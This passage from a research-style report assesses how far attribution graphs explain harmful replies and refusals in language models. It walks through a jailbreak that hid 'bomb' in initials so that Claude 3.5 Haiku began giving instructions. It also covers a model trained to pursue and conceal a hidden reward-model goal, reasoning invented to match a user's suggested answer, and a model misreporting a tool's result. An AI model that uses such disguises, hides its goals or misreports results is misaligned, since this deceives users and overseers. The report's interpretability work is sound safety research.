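Here y(ℓ) is the recorded output, a and a′ are the feature's old and new activity, and d(ℓ) is its decoder vector for that layer. In a second run, they hold the MLP outputs in the range at these values and let the layers after the range respond. In the example, both layers end up at 1 − 1 = 0, as they should. The drawback is that nothing inside the range can react to the change. If the range covers layers 1 to 5 and the change affects a feature at layer 3, the fixed outputs at layers 4 and 5 at least partly overwrite the consequences.

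Iterative patching lets a change to one feature affect later features within the patched range. After changing the feature, the software recalculates every feature that reads from the layers in the range, then passes the resulting residual stream back to the model at the end of the range. But inside the range, the transcoder determines how later features respond, not the deployed model. Errors can also cascade through the repeated encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues therefore consider iterative patching less suitable for checking a graph. Hanna and colleagues report that it is nevertheless the default in the circuit-tracer library, which also offers constrained patching. Analysts reporting an intervention should state which method they used and over which layers.

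### Results that the method guarantees

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. Suppose feature A has an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to feature B, so the edge between them is 2. Setting A to zero removes the decoder vectors used to calculate the edge, and the attention patterns stay frozen, as they were in the graph. B's input therefore falls by 2, whatever the deployed model would otherwise have done. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such direct effects almost have to match the graph, and that they must match when the patched range ends at the layer where B reads its input.

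Suppose the graph claims that A excites B, B excites C and C raises token X. Suppressing A then weakens B automatically, so only the effects on C and X are evidence for the graph. Even a change in the output can be uninformative if the range of patched layers runs to the last layer, because every MLP output is then fixed and the model cannot respond to the suppression. The range should end before the features that supposedly carry the effect.

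Researchers can also use a graph to predict where an effect should fade. In the acronym prompt that the model completes with "DAG", the features for "Analytics" act mainly through intermediate features at layer 13 and beyond. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected that suppressing the "Analytics" features would have a steady effect on the output as long as the patched range ended before layer 13, and that the effect would shrink as the range included more of those intermediate features.

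Predictions that something will not change are also valuable. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from the player's name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" but a smaller effect on the features on the other path, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

A striking intervention result can still be misleading. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final digit of 6 in 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have produced 92, as if the final digits were 6 and 6, but the model answered 91.

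Testing each link separately is not enough to establish a chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes that dependencies in neural networks are generally not transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. To test a claim that a phrase in the prompt led to a harmful token through three steps, the analyst has to change the first step and measure the last.

### How well graphs predict the effects

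Ameisen and colleagues measured the agreement across whole graphs as well as in chosen examples. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn, recorded how much the activity of later features changed relative to its original level, and compared these changes with the graph's influence scores. The average Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered, was 0.72, where 1 means the order is identical.

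This is good evidence that influence scores are more than an artefact of the transcoder, but three choices in the comparison weaken it. The comparison used absolute values, so a graph could get the direction of an effect wrong without lowering the measured agreement. It also included pairs of features with direct edges, for which some agreement is automatic. Finally, Ameisen and colleagues patched only the feature's own layer and the next two, a range they call arbitrary. They suggest that one reason predictions may fail is that initially inactive components can switch on and dampen the change.

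A feature's total influence on the output predicted its effect on the model's next-token probabilities better than its direct edges did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activity. This supports using influence for pruning, though the researchers tried several ranges of layers in this test.

*DifFRACT* repeated the test between features on an image generator, using per-layer transcoders. For each of 86 graphs, it took the 30 most influential features, switched off each one in the original model and measured the effect on the other 29. The correlation between predicted influence and measured effect averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, and ranged from 0.32 to 0.90 across single graphs. Pairs with similar predicted influence could differ tenfold or more in their actual effect. A graph can therefore be a fair guide to which features matter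 most but still give a poor estimate of how much a particular one matters.

In a third experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to the deployed model and to the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting shifts in the residual stream. One layer later, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is relative to the size of the deployed model's shift, a cosine of 0.8 means the error must be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So nearly all the disagreement at this layer is in direction, and the replacement model gets the size of the shift roughly right.

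Further downstream, errors in direction grow gradually, but errors in size can become what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic, and larger CLTs do worse. They suspect this happens because the deployed model rescales its residual stream after a change, while the local replacement model keeps using the scaling factors from the original run. PLTs have similar errors in direction and smaller errors in size at first, but the errors in size grow slightly faster in the largest PLTs.

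Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers later but much less well many layers later. The path of interest in a harmful reply often runs from a word in the prompt, which the model processes in its early layers, to a token it produces in the last, so predictions along that path are the least reliable.

### Choices that flatter a graph

Most published interventions are much stronger than switching a feature off. Ameisen and colleagues usually set a group of features to −1 times its original activity, and often needed larger negative multiples to change the output meaningfully. One group in the acronym graph had a minor effect at −1 but a clear one at −5. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they set the Texas features to −4 times their activity and the California features to 10 times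 theirs. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44 to 9 percent, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30 percent. The default multipliers in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* are −2 and 20.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need to overcompensate because an intervention captures only part of a mechanism, even when the graph is right about it. That is plausible, since a concept is often spread over many features and some of it is in the error terms. But a feature with only a minor role would also need a strong push, so an effect that appears only at −5 could have either explanation. An intervention at −5 also puts the model in a state that it would not reach by itself, because a feature's activity is never negative in normal use.

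*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that common types of intervention push a model's activity away from its natural range, and proved that in some simple settings this is inevitable with enough interventions. An intervention that does this can produce the predicted output by an unrelated route. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention succeeded through a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Other researchers dispute how common such cases are.

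Choosing the range of layers by its result can also exaggerate an effect. For each group of features, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges and reported the one that suppressed the output most. When the outcome is a rate estimated from sampled replies, this method favors ranges whose rates are low by chance. Suppose 60 percent of replies are harmful whether or not the features are suppressed. If an analyst tries ten ranges with 100 replies each, the lowest rate will average about 52 or 53 percent, an apparent drop of 7 to 8 points.

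Moving a whole group of features at once makes an effect easier to find but harder to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation, which uses groups, as very coarse because a graph makes predictions about every feature at every layer and these tests check only the general direction. Groups are still useful because two features may each be sufficient for an output. Removing only one of them then changes nothing, so single-feature tests miss both causes, according to *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. A sensible compromise is to suppress the whole group first, then parts of it.

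Freezing attention during an intervention hides a different kind of failure in the graph, because the model cannot redirect its attention in response to the change, as the deployed model could. In the multiple-choice question about World War II, Ameisen and colleagues found that freezing attention fixed the answer, so an intervention under those conditions could not have revealed what determined it.

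### A stricter protocol

An investigator can guard against these problems by writing a plan before seeing any results. The plan should name the features, the layers, the new activity levels, the expected effect on the output and at least one thing that should stay the same. If the layers have to come from a sweep, the investigator can choose them on one set of replies and measure the effect on a new set.

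When an analyst changes a feature's activity, the new level should be one that the model reaches naturally. To suppress a feature, the analyst can usually set it to zero, because most features are inactive on most text. To activate a missing refusal feature, the analyst can use its level on a similar prompt that the model refused. Zero is less natural for a graph made from neurons, which are seldom completely inactive. A common alternative is to set them to their average, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges the objection that this can also put the model in an unnatural state and remove variation it relies on. If natural levels have no effect, the analyst can increase the strength step by step and report the effect at each step.

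*reward-lens* (2026) describes a tool that can help detect unnatural states. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal runs, scaled by how much each direction usually varies, and flags distances above 2. A fixed cut-off needs care because this distance grows with the number of dimensions. For a bell-shaped distribution over 2,560 numbers, a typical normal activation is already about √2,560, or 51, from the average. Comparing the patched activation with a sample of normal ones is safer.

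*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that interventions at one token position changed the confidence that Gemma 3 stated, while the same interventions at the next position had a markedly different effect. Both moved the model's activity about equally far from normal, so general disruption could not explain the difference.

Random features provide another control. *Probe Prompting* draws a random group of features from outside every labelled group, with the same number in each layer as the group under test. The random features should also be active on the prompt and change the residual stream by a similar amount, since suppressing inactive features does nothing. A stricter control is a group that an analyst might have chosen without a graph. In *DifFRACT*, features chosen from the graph corrected an object's colour with less damage to the object than features chosen because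 they were active at the same time.

The main test should let attention change, and a second run should freeze it for comparison. If suppression works only when attention is frozen, the graph may be right about the path, but the deployed model can compensate when that path is suppressed. Free attention is also more practical for testing whole replies, because the original run contains no attention patterns for tokens the model has not yet written.

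Finally, experimenters should measure both the logit of the target token and the share of harmful replies over many samples. If the target is the fiftieth token, each sample should continue from the original 49 tokens before it. The judges should not know which condition produced each reply, and they need a category for incoherent text so that they don't mistake an intervention that merely breaks the model for one that makes it safe.

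### A worked example

In the malware example from the previous section, two of the three graphs included a middle step in which "penetration test" activated features for authorised security work. Suppose the analyst tests whether those features contributed to the harmful output by sampling 100 replies in each of three conditions, with attention patterns free to change. 60 replies are harmful without intervention, 35 with the features set to zero, and 55 with a matched random group of features set to zero.

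For two rates p and q from n replies each, the approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

(p − q) ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

| Comparison | Drop in harmful replies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention to suppression | 25 points | 12 to 38 |
| No intervention to random control | 5 points | −9 to 19 |
| Random control to suppression | 20 points | 6 to 34 |

The last row matters most because it removes any effect of disturbing the model in general. Its interval excludes zero, which supports the claim that these features contributed to the harmful replies, but the size of the contribution is still very uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 730 replies per condition.

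With the features turned off, 35 of 100 replies were still harmful, more than half the original number. This result doesn't support the claim that the model complied because of these features. The remaining harmful replies may depend on another route, on features outside the group or on something the transcoder missed.

One random group is also a weak control, since another might have given 45. With 20 random groups, the analyst could check whether the tested group has the lowest rate of all, which would happen by chance about one time in 21. The evidence would also be much weaker if the analyst had chosen the best of ten layer ranges after seeing the results. If the true rates are equal, a difference of 20 points or more in either direction has a probability of about 0.0045. Multiplying by ten to account for the ten ranges gives 0.045, just below the usual limit of 0.05.

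Researchers also need to read the replies, because suppression can make a reply harmless by turning it into gibberish. Suppose the 40 harmless replies without intervention were all refusals, while the 65 after suppression were 45 refusals and 20 pieces of gibberish. Refusals would then have risen by only 5, and most of the apparent improvement would have come from damage to the model.

A clean result shows that the features matter, but not that they act through the path in the graph. If the graph shows them activating features for complying, the analyst can suppress them again while holding the complying features at their original levels. If the graph is right, the rate of harmful replies should return to nearly 60 percent. If it stays near 35 percent, the features affect the output some other way.

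### Tests that need no surrogate

Some checks don't need transcoders, and the easiest is to edit the prompt. In the joint 2025 post on circuit research, Nanda and Lindsey note that observing a model's behaviour on a well-chosen mix of prompts can be a highly effective way to form hypotheses about its mechanisms. In the malware case, the analyst could replace "penetration test" with a neutral phrase and sample another 100 replies. If the rate of harmful replies hardly changes, a graph that gives the phrase a central role is probably wrong, unless something else in the prompt was enough to produce the same reply.

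Prompt edits can also test the middle step. If the phrase works by suggesting authorisation, adding "I have written permission from the owner" to a prompt that doesn't mention a penetration test should raise the rate of harmful outputs. Several wordings are needed because any single edit may change more than the analyst intended.

Activation patching tests a model's internal activations without dividing them into features. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes it as a way to find which activations determine a model's behaviour on two similar prompts that differ in one key detail. The analyst runs the model on the prompt it refuses, saves the residual stream at one layer and token position, and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the prompt that produces the harmful output. If the model now refuses, the residual stream at that place carried information that decided the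 outcome. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens so that positions match.

Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map that can be compared with the graph. If the graph shows information leaving the words "penetration test" around layer 15, patching those positions should matter before layer 15 and much less afterwards. For a model with 40 layers and a prompt of 50 tokens, the map takes 2,000 runs. Nanda's attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the same effects much faster, so an analyst can use it to find the layers and positions that seem to matter and then patch only those.

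The map shows where the decisive information was but not what it meant, because a patch replaces everything at that position. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (2023) describes a more precise version that changes only the information passed along chosen paths. The original form of path patching can separate an attention head's effect on where a later head attends from its effect on what the later head copies, so it can test the part of the computation that frozen attention leaves out.

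These tests are most informative when their results differ from those of the feature interventions. Suppose patching the residual stream at "penetration test" makes the model refuse, but suppressing every feature at that position does not. The position clearly mattered, so the information was probably in the error nodes or came from the token itself and the attention layers, which transcoder features don't represent. The graph may still be right about the features it contains, but it misses the part of the computation that decided this reply.

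## What published graphs of harmful outputs and refusals explained

The best-documented graphs of a harmful reply come from Lindsey and colleagues, who studied a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse) that partly worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced several tokens of the reply and tested parts of their explanation on the model itself. Most other public cases involve refusals or unwanted replies that weren't dangerous.

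### A disguised weapons request that partly succeeded

Lindsey and colleagues investigated why a model began to answer a harmful request instead of refusing at once, and why it stopped when it did. The user had hidden the word "bomb" in the initials of a harmless-looking phrase, then asked the model to decode it and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word and one sentence of instructions, then began a new sentence with "However" and declined to go into detail.

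The first graph, made for comparison, traces "I", the opening token of the model's refusal when a user asked the same question directly. In it, features for "bomb" and "make" combine to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous requests and then features for refusing, which raise the logit for "I".

The reply to the jailbreak opened with the decoded word, spelled correctly, but the graph shows no sign that the model had already represented the concept of a bomb. Each letter has its own path, from a word in the phrase to features that promote that word's initial, and the paths meet only at the output. The model also had about a 10 percent chance of misspelling the word, for example as "BOMBO", which is consistent with assembling letters without a target word. If this explanation is right, the model had no representation of the dangerous request at that point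 and so no basis for refusing. One group of letter features made no positive contribution to the output, which doesn't fit the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues found this surprising and left it unexplained.

Once the word was in the text, the model could have refused, but it restated the request and answered it. The graphs for the next few tokens mostly show copying and grammar, with no strong path towards a refusal. They can't show why a refusal didn't start, because the features that would have caused one were inactive or nearly inactive.

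To find the reason, Lindsey and colleagues had to compare the model's feature activity with its activity on the direct request. On the decoded word, two features related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 30 and 10 percent of their highest levels in the direct request. The features for making a bomb were inactive on that word but became active a few tokens later, when the model itself wrote about making one. They therefore suspected that attention had failed to connect the decoded word with the earlier request for instructions.

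They tested this by activating one of the "make a bomb" features on the decoded word, at ten times its later level. The harmful-request features became active, and the model could now refuse immediately. As a control, they activated other early features that respond to the word "bomb" more generally. This raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to 6 percent, but did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength. The control suggests that the effect depended on the idea of making a bomb, and not just on pushing the model towards the topic. But ten times the later level is far outside the normal range, and the test worked only when attention patterns could change. The test supports the claim that the model lacked a particular representation, but it is still a hypothesis that attention caused the gap.

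The researchers also traced the word "However", which began the model's refusal. In the graph, harmful-request features combine with "new sentence" features, which fire on full stops, to make this word more likely. This suggests that the model would have refused earlier if it had not been in the middle of a sentence. Its output probabilities are consistent with that explanation. Just after restating the request, it had about a 5 percent chance of starting a refusal with "I". One word into the instructions, about 30 percent of continuations still avoided giving them. After the first ingredient, the model was very likely to keep listing ingredients until the end of the clause or sentence.

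When Lindsey and colleagues set the "new sentence" features to zero, the result depended on whether attention was frozen. With attention frozen, the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. This agrees with the graph, in which one group of refusal features suppresses "However" and promotes "I". With attention free to change, the model kept complying. The features mattered for the refusal, but mainly through their effect on attention, which the graph leaves out. Someone who ran only the frozen version would have concluded that removing these features makes the model refuse sooner, but in the deployed model, removing them prevented the refusal.

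A change to the prompt provided separate evidence that the end of a sentence is where the model can refuse. If so, a reply without sentence breaks should delay the refusal, and the researchers found that preventing such breaks made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. But replacing one word of the phrase with another that started with the same letter made the model likely to refuse just after restating the request. The explanation may therefore not apply even to a nearly identical prompt.

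Lindsey and colleagues give no replacement or completeness scores for this case, so it is unclear how much of the model's computation on these tokens the features captured.

### Refusals that led back to error nodes

The same researchers looked for features that contribute to refusals in general. They drew graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public test set and ranked the features by their average influence. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused. These features formed several loose groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no signal.

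Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, responded mostly to ordinary text. More general "harmful request" features responded mostly to chats and received input from the specific ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned about separate dangers from general text and that later training connected them to refusal. The 200 graphs provide broader evidence than a single case about which features recur, but Lindsey and colleagues don't report how many of the graphs explained the refusal well.

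In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey describe a refusal that was much harder to explain than it first appeared. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a prompt that spelled out the weapon's name with spaces between the letters. Chen and Lindsey had planned to use this prompt as a baseline because they expected it to fall somewhere between the direct request and the successful jailbreak.

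In the graph for "I", the separate letters activated features for "bomb", which activated features for harmful requests and refusals. But the researchers found no features specific to making a bomb, and the word "make" had little influence. One bomb feature promoted several of the harmful-request features, but that feature alone couldn't explain the refusal, because it was even more active when a user asked how to detect a bomb, a question the model answers. The other inputs to the early harmful-request features came largely from error nodes.

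Although the graph didn't explain the refusal, it suggested a useful test. If "make" hardly mattered, replacing it with "detect" shouldn't change the reply. When the researchers made that edit, the model refused the harmless question as well, and the first sentence of its reply implied that the user had asked about creating weapons. The model also refused an otherwise plain question about detecting a bomb when the weapon's name had spaces between its letters. When the researchers hid the harmless question in initials, as in the successful jailbreak, the model answered it fully. These results come from the deployed model's replies, so they establish, whatever the graph's quality, that the spacing can cause an unnecessary refusal.

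The researchers then traced "creating", the word that misdescribed the harmless question. In this graph, the concept of a bomb combines with refusal features, which promote naming a forbidden activity. Interventions supported this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features that promote "bomb" to −10 times their activity, the features that promote "making" fell to 1 percent of their original level, and the model instead declined to identify specific people or groups. When they suppressed the refusal features by the same factor, the model wrote "bomb detection", which correctly described the question. The graph therefore explained the wrong word much better than it explained the refusal.

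Anthropic suggests that the spaced-out letters may resemble jailbreaks from the model's training, but the researchers found no feature for disguised text that would support this. The lack of such a feature is only weak evidence against the idea, because much of the input to the harmful-request features comes from error nodes.

Labels were another problem. In the public examples, some features in the graph appear to be about making bombs, which would contradict the researchers' reading. The researchers had labelled the features from a different, internal dataset, then checked the labels with more varied prompts. One feature also responded to usernames containing the word "bomb" and to a bomb emoji. An outsider relying on the public examples could have concluded that the model refused because it recognised a request to make a bomb, and would have had no reason to try the edit.

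Error nodes left even more unexplained in the graph for the garbled request for a password-stealing macro, where they made up almost every node on the disguised words. Ameisen and colleagues report no intervention for this prompt and no score for its graph.

The successful jailbreak may have been easier to trace partly because of how the user disguised the request. The jailbreak hid a word by spreading it over ordinary English words, which a transcoder trained on ordinary text can represent. The other two prompts used unusual spacing, capitals or garbled spelling.

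### A model trained to have a hidden goal

A graph is easier to judge when someone already knows why the model misbehaves. Lindsey and colleagues studied such a case, a model that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included fictional documents in which reward models, the automated graders used in training, wrongly prefer certain behaviours. The model learned to do what these graders supposedly prefer, and its developers also trained it not to reveal this motive. The resulting behaviours were odd but not dangerous, such as recommending chocolate in a soup.

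Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features for the model, using the fictional documents and other general text but no chats. One feature represented the graders' biases. It was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one of 100 when the same text had no chat formatting. Leaving out chat data did little harm here because the important concept also appeared in the documents.

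They drew graphs for three unwanted replies, then suppressed the features related to the graders' biases:

| Unwanted behaviour | Token traced | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem just written | "And" | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency number | first word of the added paragraph | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | first word of the added paragraph | 56% | 0% |
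| Naming an ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | "chocolate" | "vegetables" |

In the poem example, the bias features combine with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. The starting rate of 48 percent is well below the model's normal rate of 85 percent for adding such a verse, so the two figures presumably measure different things. Suppressing the features still lowered the rate substantially, but the model sometimes added a verse anyway.

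The law-school result is more striking. Before the intervention, 49 of 50 sampled continuations contained one of the two pieces of irrelevant advice. Afterwards, three of 50 did (6 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson interval of about 2 to 16 percent). Lindsey and colleagues report no control with random features, so general disruption of the model may account for some of the drop.

The soup example shows why a graph can be useful even when an intervention works. Suppressing the bias features changed the answer, but that doesn't show how much of the support for "chocolate" came from the hidden goal. In the graph, the path from these features to "chocolate" is weak, and stronger paths run directly to it from features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs. Training had directly rewarded the model for recommending chocolate, and the researchers think this created a separate habit. The hidden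 goal contributed enough to decide between two answers, but most of the support for "chocolate" came from elsewhere.

Here the researchers knew about the goal before they looked for features. They had a similar advantage in a case of misleading reasoning by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model was given a cosine it couldn't calculate, and the user suggested an answer. The graph shows the model working backwards from that suggestion to invent an intermediate step. Suppressing the features involved made the invented number less likely, and changing the suggestion changed the reasoning to match. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to the suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about the result, so the case doesn't show how the method would perform in an audit where researchers had no such guess.

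### Dangerous medical advice from a small open model

Arora and colleagues studied a more serious failure, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives dangerous advice to a hurried user who has lost track of their medication. An earlier study had tested about 150 variations of the prompt, and the rate of harmful replies ranged from 0 to 88.5 percent across them.

For each variation, the researchers' automated system, ADAG, traced the five most likely tokens at the last position before the reply. The graphs therefore cover the start of the reply, not the sentence that contains the dangerous advice. They are built from neurons, which ADAG sorted into 20 clusters and labelled.

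Arora and colleagues then tested each cluster on the original prompt by setting its neurons to zero or doubling their activity, and generated 50 replies for each setting. Without intervention, 28 percent of replies were harmful. The table gives their published results for five clusters, with shortened labels. The correlation shows whether harmful replies were more common on prompts where a cluster contributed more.

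| Cluster | Neurons | Correlation with harm | Harmful at zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting to pill safety | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Complaint about earlier advice | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Deflecting for safety | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Framing unsafe advice | 38 | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

Changing the first two clusters had the effects their correlations suggest. Removing the 13 pill-safety neurons roughly tripled the rate of harmful replies. Doubling the cluster that responds to a word in the user's complaint about earlier advice had a similar effect. This is strong evidence that both clusters can influence whether the model gives dangerous advice.

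Removing either of the next two clusters eliminated the harmful replies, the opposite of what their correlations suggest, since both contributed more on prompts with fewer harmful replies. The label "deflecting for safety" would also have been misleading, because removing a safeguard should make harm more common. Arora and colleagues think the 51-neuron cluster is involved in following instructions generally. If so, removing it may have stopped the model from giving the requested advice at all. Removing the last cluster increased harm, although its label and correlation both suggested a decrease. An investigator relying only on the labels and correlations would have got the direction wrong for three of the five clusters.

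Some interventions also made the replies less coherent. Setting the pill-safety neurons to zero raised the share of incoherent replies from 5 percent to 21 percent. The measured harm rate also depends heavily on the judge. The earlier study reported a harm rate of 5.5 percent for the same prompt, but it used a different model and different instructions to judge the replies.

### Paired graphs of jailbreaks on Llama 2

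Wagle and colleagues found four successful attacks among their 30 prompt pairs for a Llama 2 chat model and tried to stop them. In each case, they switched off the three strongest features that had appeared under attack, and the model still didn't refuse. They state in the abstract that targeted interventions made the model more robust, but their results show no such improvement. The four failures are weak evidence against the intervention, because one that works half the time would fail four times in a row about 6 percent of the time.

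Unlike most of the other studies, this one publishes detailed fidelity figures, and they are poor. The surrogate's output had a KL divergence from the original model's of 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. Error nodes guarantee the close match, so the second figure is the informative one, although Wagle and colleagues interpret the difference as showing that error nodes make the graph faithful. Giving each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.4, so the features alone did far worse than a uniform guess.

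The main graphs cover only the first six of the model's 32 layers. The text reports explained variance above 98 percent for every layer, but the detailed results give 21 percent for layer 3 and 44 percent for layer 5, both of which are among the six layers graphed. Edges connect only features at the same token position, so the graphs can't show how a word in the prompt affected a later one.

It isn't always clear that a reply was harmful, because the researchers generated only ten tokens. One reply they counted as a successful attack begins with "As a responsible and ethical AI language". They explain that longer versions continue with technical content.

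Their main positive finding was that "path rerouting", a measure of how much the strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph change under attack, correlated with attack success. The correlation was 0.46, with a p-value of 0.010, or 0.04 after a simple correction for testing four measures. When they extended the graphs to 16 layers, the correlation fell to 0.21, which chance could easily explain. Across the 30 pairs, the measure's values on the original graphs were also almost unrelated to its values on the 16-layer graphs. On 500 further pairs with unrelated topics, the measure was always zero because the paired graphs had no paths in common.

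Wagle and colleagues attribute the weaker result to poor transcoders in the added layers. That may be part of the reason, but the transcoders in layers 3 and 5 of the original analysis were at least as poor. The study therefore provides little evidence about why the four attacks worked, and even less about attribution graphs made from good transcoders.

### Two unwanted answers in a 2026 system card

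Developers have also begun to use graphs when they test models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, describes graphs of two unwanted answers. These graphs use weakly causal crosscoders, a kind of dictionary that covers several layers at once, so the scores published for transcoder graphs don't measure the quality of these ones.

In the first case, the model called an external tool to solve a maths problem. The tool returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. In an initial analysis, the researchers found active features related to deception, so they investigated whether the model was misreporting the result on purpose.

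The graph shows two competing mechanisms. Attention to the tool's result promoted 492, while attention to an answer the model had already computed while reading the question promoted 491. The second mechanism was stronger, so the model answered 491. Anthropic concludes that this number came from the earlier calculation rather than from an intention to deceive.

Deception features became active after the model had written 491. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, and its description of the next token included the phrase "a subtly wrong answer". The researchers infer that the model recognised the discrepancy after creating it. This evidence is compatible with the graph because it concerns later tokens, whereas the graph explains only the number.

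An intervention would strengthen the case for an innocent explanation. If the earlier calculation produced the false report, suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 91 at the question should make the model more likely to report 492. Anthropic describes no such test and gives no fidelity score for the graph. The graph supports the claim that the earlier calculation contributed to the false report, but it can't rule out a contribution from deception that the crosscoder missed.

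The second answer came from a training exercise in which the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept answering 48. The graph traced "48" to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem, which suggests that the model had memorised the answer. The system card describes no intervention here either, but there is good independent evidence, because the training data contained an error and the model had received a higher reward for answering 48. An investigator with access to the training records could look for similar evidence after other incidents.

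### Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts

None of these cases shows how often attribution graphs succeed on harmful replies. The closest figure is the one-quarter estimate from Lindsey and colleagues, who say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely. They don't define "satisfying" insight or say how many prompts they tried. The estimate also covers many kinds of prompt, including poems and arithmetic. The rate for harmful requests could be lower, especially if users disguise them with unusual spelling.

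Researchers who can choose their prompts can find good examples even with a modest success rate. If each prompt had an independent one-in-four chance of success, someone who tried ten would have a 94 percent chance of at least one good case, while an investigator with a single incident would have a 25 percent chance. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their published cases are "undoubtedly a biased sample", and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

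The researchers defend the cases as existence proofs. One well-tested reply is enough to show that a model can spell a dangerous word without first representing what it means, however many other graphs fail. To avoid choosing only results that agreed with them, the researchers fixed their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and tried to choose the cases before running the tests. Selection is therefore a bigger problem for judging how typical the cases are than for judging whether each explanation is correct.

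The strength of this defence depends on how well each claim was tested. An intervention with a control supports the claim that the jailbreak reply lacked a "make a bomb" representation. The graph's account of the later turn to refusal failed when attention was free to change, and the malware graph was not tested with any intervention.

An existence proof also cannot support a claim that something was absent. Lindsey and colleagues warn of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation. They would treat finding no problem in a model as only very modest evidence that the model is safe. The same caution applies when the graph of a harmful reply contains no sign of deception.

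Automation could make it easier to measure a success rate. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically, then had a language model pick out interesting ones for people to review. The reviewed cases were still selected for interest, but from a known total. A developer could do something similar by taking every harmful reply from a round of safety testing, choosing target tokens by a fixed rule and publishing the failures along with the successes. Wagle and colleagues did report the outcome of all 30 of their attacks, but their surrogate was too poor to show how often a good surrogate would succeed.
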